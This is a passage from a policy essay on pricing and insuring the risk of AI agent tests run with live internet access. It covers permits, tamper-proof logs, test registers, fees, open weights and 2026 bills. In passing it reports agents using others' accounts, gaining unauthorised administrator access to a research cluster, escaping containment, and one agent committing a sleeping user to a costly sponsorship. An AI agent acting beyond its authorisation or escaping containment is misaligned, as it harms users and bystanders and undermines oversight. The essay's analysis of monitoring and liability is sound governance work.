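| Stored sensor data | A log of every action, with a copy at an outside custodian | Well |
| Proof of $5 million per company | Cover that grows with the number and type of runs | Badly, if the sum is fixed |
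| Crash reports and police notices | None | Victims may notice nothing |

Monitoring has to rely on software because the tests are so large. OpenAI would have needed 2,100 people a day, in three shifts, to have one person watching each of the 700 agents in its July test at all times.

A test car has a number plate, drives in an area the city knows about and records its mileage, and anyone it hits is nearby. An AI agent may have nothing that identifies it, go anywhere on the internet, act through a stranger's account and harm firms in several countries at once. Whoever runs it after release can also change it. Each of these differences has a partial remedy.

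### Whose agent was it?

An agent's closest equivalent to a number plate is an identifier, a signed code in every request that lets an outside firm look up the developer. Other companies need a common standard to recognise the code. In September, House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the federal standards agency NIST to write standards for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill aims to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks.

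An identifier is least useful when an agent misbehaves, because an agent that logs in with a stolen password looks like the password's owner. OpenAI's agents did use other people's accounts. The developer could instead send all test traffic through a few network addresses that the regulator has on file, so that a victim's records would contain an address that leads back to the developer. But if the agent takes over someone else's machine and works from there, the address would lead to that machine's owner instead, who is another victim.

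The developer's logs record what an agent did, whatever name it used. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A log would show that he had authorised the agent to approach the organisers but not to agree to a sponsorship.

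In a developer's own test, the permit's list of allowed systems can take the place of a user's instructions. As soon as an agent acts on a system outside the list, the developer becomes liable to that system's owner. The developer must store the log where the agents can't alter it. This is difficult because agents may gain access they weren't meant to have, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

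Insurers also need logs of comparable runs, which the method of Xu and colleagues depends on. A permit could make runs comparable by sorting tests into classes, each with a fixed set of tools and a maximum number of steps. Insurers could then price each class from that class's history. Open-ended tests, which are probably the most dangerous, would fall into a class with little history and should start at a high rate.

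### A register of tests and a duty to notify

A register of tests could serve the same purpose for agents as California's notice to local authorities does for cars. Each entry would give the dates, the number of runs, the network addresses and the insurer. A firm that found strange activity in its records could ask the regulator whether the activity matched any test.

If the register were public, competitors would learn when a company was testing a new model, and criminals would learn which addresses to imitate to get a developer blamed. The regulator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the entries confidential and doing the matching itself. But a register can't help a clinic that hasn't noticed a break-in.

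The developer should therefore also be required to search its logs after every test and tell the owner of each outside system what the agents did there, when, through which account, and where to send a claim. If an agent used a customer's account on someone else's service, the developer should tell both the customer and the service.

One problem is that the developer would be reporting its own debts. Suppose an intrusion costs it $2 million in damages and has a 1 in 10 chance of coming to light if the developer hides it. Hiding the intrusion then saves money on average unless the extra penalty for concealment is more than $18 million. A start-up can't pay that, so the regulator also needs a threat that works on companies without money, such as a ban on further tests. The outside custodian should also run the same search on its own copy of the logs.

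### Cover that follows the developer abroad

Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Even with one victim and a simple complaint, it was unclear which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied, and the claim never went ahead.

A permit can spare bystanders much of this by setting the terms of the insurance policy. The policy would apply wherever the developer ran its tests and cover harm anywhere in the world, and the insurer would have to answer claims in the victim's own country. A hospital abroad could then claim from an insurer that risks losing its licence if it refuses valid claims.

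Worldwide cover would cost more, and insurers may exclude countries where they can't predict what courts will award. A developer could also avoid the requirement by testing through a foreign subsidiary. The law can prevent this by applying to every company in the group if any of them sells in the country. It still wouldn't apply to a foreign developer with no customers there.

### Changed models and downloadable weights

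Developers and deployers keep changing their agents, so a price can go out of date within months. Weil proposes that insurers cover a developer's operations as a whole for a year at a time. He compares this to insurance for workplace injuries, where the employer pays a premium on its estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. A developer could do the same with its estimated number of agent runs. The insurer would reassess the policy after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated, or the release of a model's weights.

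Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, similarly requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before use and again whenever they change significantly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including conformity assessment requirement for high-risk AI systems*. Deciding which changes are significant is hard, because a deployer can make a harmless agent dangerous just by giving it a password.

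Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Once a developer publishes them, it can no longer count the runs, keep the logs or switch the model off, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer then cannot be charged a fee per run. A single fee at release would have to cover the expected harm from all later use. If 100 outside groups each caused $7 million of expected harm, as in the test programme priced below, the fee would be $700 million, which few developers that give a model away could pay.

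Charging whoever runs the agents makes more sense. Above some number of runs, anyone testing an agent built on downloaded weights would need the same permit, logs and insurance as a developer testing its own model. Under Vietnam's law, Conventus Law explains, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate the injured party even if it managed the system properly, and can recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it. But people who download a free model rarely have such a contract, so the developer would have little reason to strengthen its safeguards before release. A scheme should keep the developer liable for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed, and require a trial while the developer can still withdraw the model.

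Some hobbyists and foreign operators will ignore the permit, and only a compensation fund could help their victims. Making open release too expensive would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in.

### The price of one test programme

Suppose that a developer plans 10,000 agent runs with a live internet connection. All the figures in the middle column are assumptions.

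| Input | Assumed value | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 10,000 | The developer can count them |
| Chance that a run reaches an outside system without permission | 1 in 10,000 | Anthropic's searches gave 1 in 47,000 and 1 in 120 million |
| Usual cost of an intrusion | $2 million | Hugging Face published no total |
| Chance that an intrusion becomes a disaster | 1 in 1,000 | No record to go on |
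| Cost of a disaster | $5 billion | Close to the estimated cost to the largest American companies of the faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 |

The developer should expect one intrusion, although there is a 37 per cent chance of none. The expected harm is:

10,000 × 1/10,000 × (0.999 × $2 million + 0.001 × $5 billion) = about $7 million

That is $700 a run. About 70 per cent of it comes from a disaster with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during the programme.

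Now suppose the developer's only asset is an insurance policy that pays up to $50 million per intrusion, the most that specialist insurers currently offer.

| | Expected harm | Covered by the policy | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intrusions | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $0 |
| Disasters | $5.00 million | $0.05 million | $4.95 million |
| **Total** | **$7.00 million** | **$2.05 million** | **$4.95 million** |

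A fair premium would be $2.05 million before the insurer's overheads and profit. The policy covers nearly every likely incident but leaves bystanders with most of the expected harm, $4.95 million. The regulator has three ways to deal with that remainder.

The fee formula gives $495 a run. With the premium, the developer pays the full $700, so it will run only the tests worth at least that much to it. But if the disaster happens during this programme, the victims will share $50 million from the policy and about $5 million from the fee. A thousand similar programmes would raise enough to pay for the one disaster expected among them, but the disaster could come in the tenth programme, before the fund has enough money, so the government would have to lend the fund the rest.

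Suppose that ten other developers add a pooled layer of coverage, each promising to pay up to $100 million after a disaster. Victims would have $1.05 billion available instead of $50 million. The pool should collect its expected payment of $1 million from the tester in advance, since otherwise rivals would be paying for the tester's risk. The fee then falls to $3.95 million. The tester's total is still $7 million, but more of the money would reach victims.

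Capping the first stage at 1,000 runs would cut the expected harm to $700,000 and the chance of a disaster to 1 in 10,000, while leaving the price per run unchanged. The main benefit is finding out early if the assumptions are badly wrong. If one run in 1,000 escapes, there is a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape in the first stage, compared with 10 per cent at the assumed rate. A first stage with no escapes would be much weaker evidence, because it would be consistent with an escape rate as high as 1 in 333.

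These three measures work best together. The cap limits the damage if the fee is set wrong, the pool pays victims, and the fee gives the developer a reason to care about harm it could never pay for.

The fee should also fall when the developer takes precautions, as it would for putting a second employee in a test car. Suppose that live monitoring costs $200 a run and halves the chance of an escape, which avoids $350 of expected harm. If monitoring lowers only the premium, the developer saves $102 a run, which is too little to justify buying it. Lowering the fee as well raises the saving to the full $350, so the developer buys the monitoring.

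Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that sees every action is well placed to charge careful customers less, but its policies would also have to cover harm to outsiders.

### The same programme at a richer developer

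The fee falls as the developer's own assets rise, because liability then does more of the work.

| Assets besides the $50 million policy | Expected payment through liability | Fee for the programme | Fee per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.05 million | $4.95 million | $495 |
| $1 billion | $3.05 million | $3.95 million | $395 |
| $5 billion or more | $7.00 million | $0 | $0 |

The last row assumes that every victim files a claim and that courts award the full loss. If half of the ordinary intrusions never led to a claim, the richest developer would still owe a $1 million fee, or $100 a run.

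Start-ups will object that they pay a fee and their largest competitors don't. Every developer pays $7 million on average, but a start-up pays a fee in advance while a rich developer faces a small chance of an enormous bill. A developer that is sure its agents can't escape will give that chance little weight. The regulator could charge every developer the $4.95 million in advance and let it subtract the fee from any damages it pays later. A rich developer would then pay more in total than the expected harm, because most programmes would end with no damages to subtract the fee from. Treating companies alike may justify the extra charge, but it would discourage some worthwhile tests.

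### Two inputs that nobody knows

The least certain inputs are the chance that a run gets out and the chance that an intrusion becomes a disaster. Multiplying or dividing each by ten gives these totals for the same 10,000 runs.

| Chance that a run gets out | Disaster in 1 in 10,000 intrusions | Disaster in 1 in 1,000 | Disaster in 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.25 million | $0.7 million | $5.2 million |
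| 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 million | $7 million | $52 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 million | $70 million | $520 million |

The price per run ranges from $25, which the developer would hardly notice, to $52,000, which would probably lead it to cancel the programme.

However, the uncertainty affects the premium much less than the fee. In the middle row, as the chance of a disaster rises a hundredfold, the fair premium for a $50 million policy rises only from $2.0 million to $2.5 million, while the fee rises from $0.5 million to $49.5 million. The premium depends mainly on how often agents escape, which developers and insurers can learn by counting. But a few thousand runs are too few to learn how often an escape becomes a disaster, which is the main factor in the fee.

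More logs won't solve this. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for prices based on logs, but the number of runs it requires rises with the fourth power of the largest possible payout. All else equal, raising the policy limit from $50 million to $5 billion would require 100 million times as many runs.

Insurers are one possible source for the risk estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could usefully estimate the size of the loss from a disaster, since they know which customers depend on which systems. Their estimates of its likelihood deserve less trust, because an insurer loses no money when it gets a hypothetical price wrong.

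A regulator can set the fee at its central estimate, but it shouldn't rely on the fee alone. If the right-hand column is plausible, the regulator should require a barrier that can contain the agents and shouldn't let the developer pay to go without one.

### Bills and proposals in 2026

Several of the bills before Congress would make developers more liable or easier to sue. Senator Josh Hawley, who is sponsoring one with Chris Murphy, called for new AI rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September, putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such bills would help victims of ordinary intrusions, but they would do little about the $4.95 million in the programme above, because the developer doesn't have that money.

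Other proposals would give the government something close to a licensing power. The Senate draft that Stan reported on would let the government block unsafe models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. It would also require the companies to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their systems. A fast shutdown lowers the price of a test. If it cut the cost of a disaster from $5 billion to $1 billion, the programme's expected harm would fall from $7 million to $3 million.

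The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire government-licensed private auditors. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as issuers of securities chose their credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He would have insurers do the checking, since they lose money if they get it wrong. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add the insurance requirement. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, without having to judge the models itself.

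That is attractive for ordinary intrusions, but Weil accepts that the premium won't reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has little more at stake than an auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

Other proposals for compulsory insurance differ mainly in how they divide the losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes mandatory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The industry pool looks misplaced, because developers can pay for recurring losses themselves and insurers can price them. Sharing those losses across the industry would make careful developers pay for careless ones.

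Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes and have developers form a mutual. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) add that the mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that most court cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers and never produce an expert investigation. Shipowners have insured each other through mutuals for about 170 years. Many of the largest American law firms also belong to mutuals, even though they compete for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But there are hundreds or thousands of shipowners and law firms, whereas a mutual of AI developers would have only a handful of members to share a $5 billion loss.

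The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead exempt frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a carrot, because companies that don't fear lawsuits have less reason to hide problems. If a $5 billion disaster counted as a critical harm, even the richest developer would owe nothing for causing it through ordinary carelessness. A fee would then have to cover the whole $5 million of expected harm from disasters.

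State laws passed by early August mostly took other approaches. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists safety measures in Illinois, safety and transparency requirements in New York, and a measure on private verification in Virginia.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

A regulator can watch for four warning signs.

**Premiums don't vary with conduct.** Monitoring that halves escapes should save the developer in the example about $1 million in premium. If insurers quote a developer without monitoring nearly the same price, they probably aren't checking for it, though similar premiums are understandable in the first year or two, before insurers have much to compare. Very cheap cover is also a bad sign, because Trout lists underpricing to win market share among the ways insurers have failed in the past, along with encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

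**There are incidents but few claims.** If 100 developers ran programmes like the one above, there should be about 100 intrusions and $200 million in claims. If only five firms claimed, either agents escaped far less often than assumed or victims didn't know whom to claim from. The custodian's logs can show which. If they show 80 escapes, the duty to notify isn't working, and the regulator should audit the developers whose victims never claimed.

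**Developers may move tests abroad or rename them.** Uber moved its cars to Arizona rather than accept a Californian permit, and agent tests are easier to move than cars. Calling a test internal is easier still. OpenAI's July test was internal, so the permit should depend on whether the agents could reach an outside computer if a barrier failed, whatever the company calls the test. Insurers can also look for undeclared tests when they settle the year's premium, by comparing the number of runs a developer declared with how much computing it used. If declared runs fell sharply while spending on computing rose, the insurer would have good reason to visit the developer.

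**Careful small firms leave.** Some firms should leave, as the Texas oil producers with the worst environmental records did after the state required bonds. The regulator needs to compare the safety records of firms that leave with those of firms that stay. Fixed costs are a common reason that careful firms leave. In the example, a start-up that needs only 100 runs has an expected harm of $70,000, and a fair premium for the insured part of that risk would be about $20,000. If insurers won't write a policy for less than $100,000, the start-up pays about five times the fair premium.

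A group policy for small developers would help, and so would a shared test environment with barriers that an insurer has inspected. A start-up could run most of its tests there without a live internet connection and buy cover only for the few that need one.
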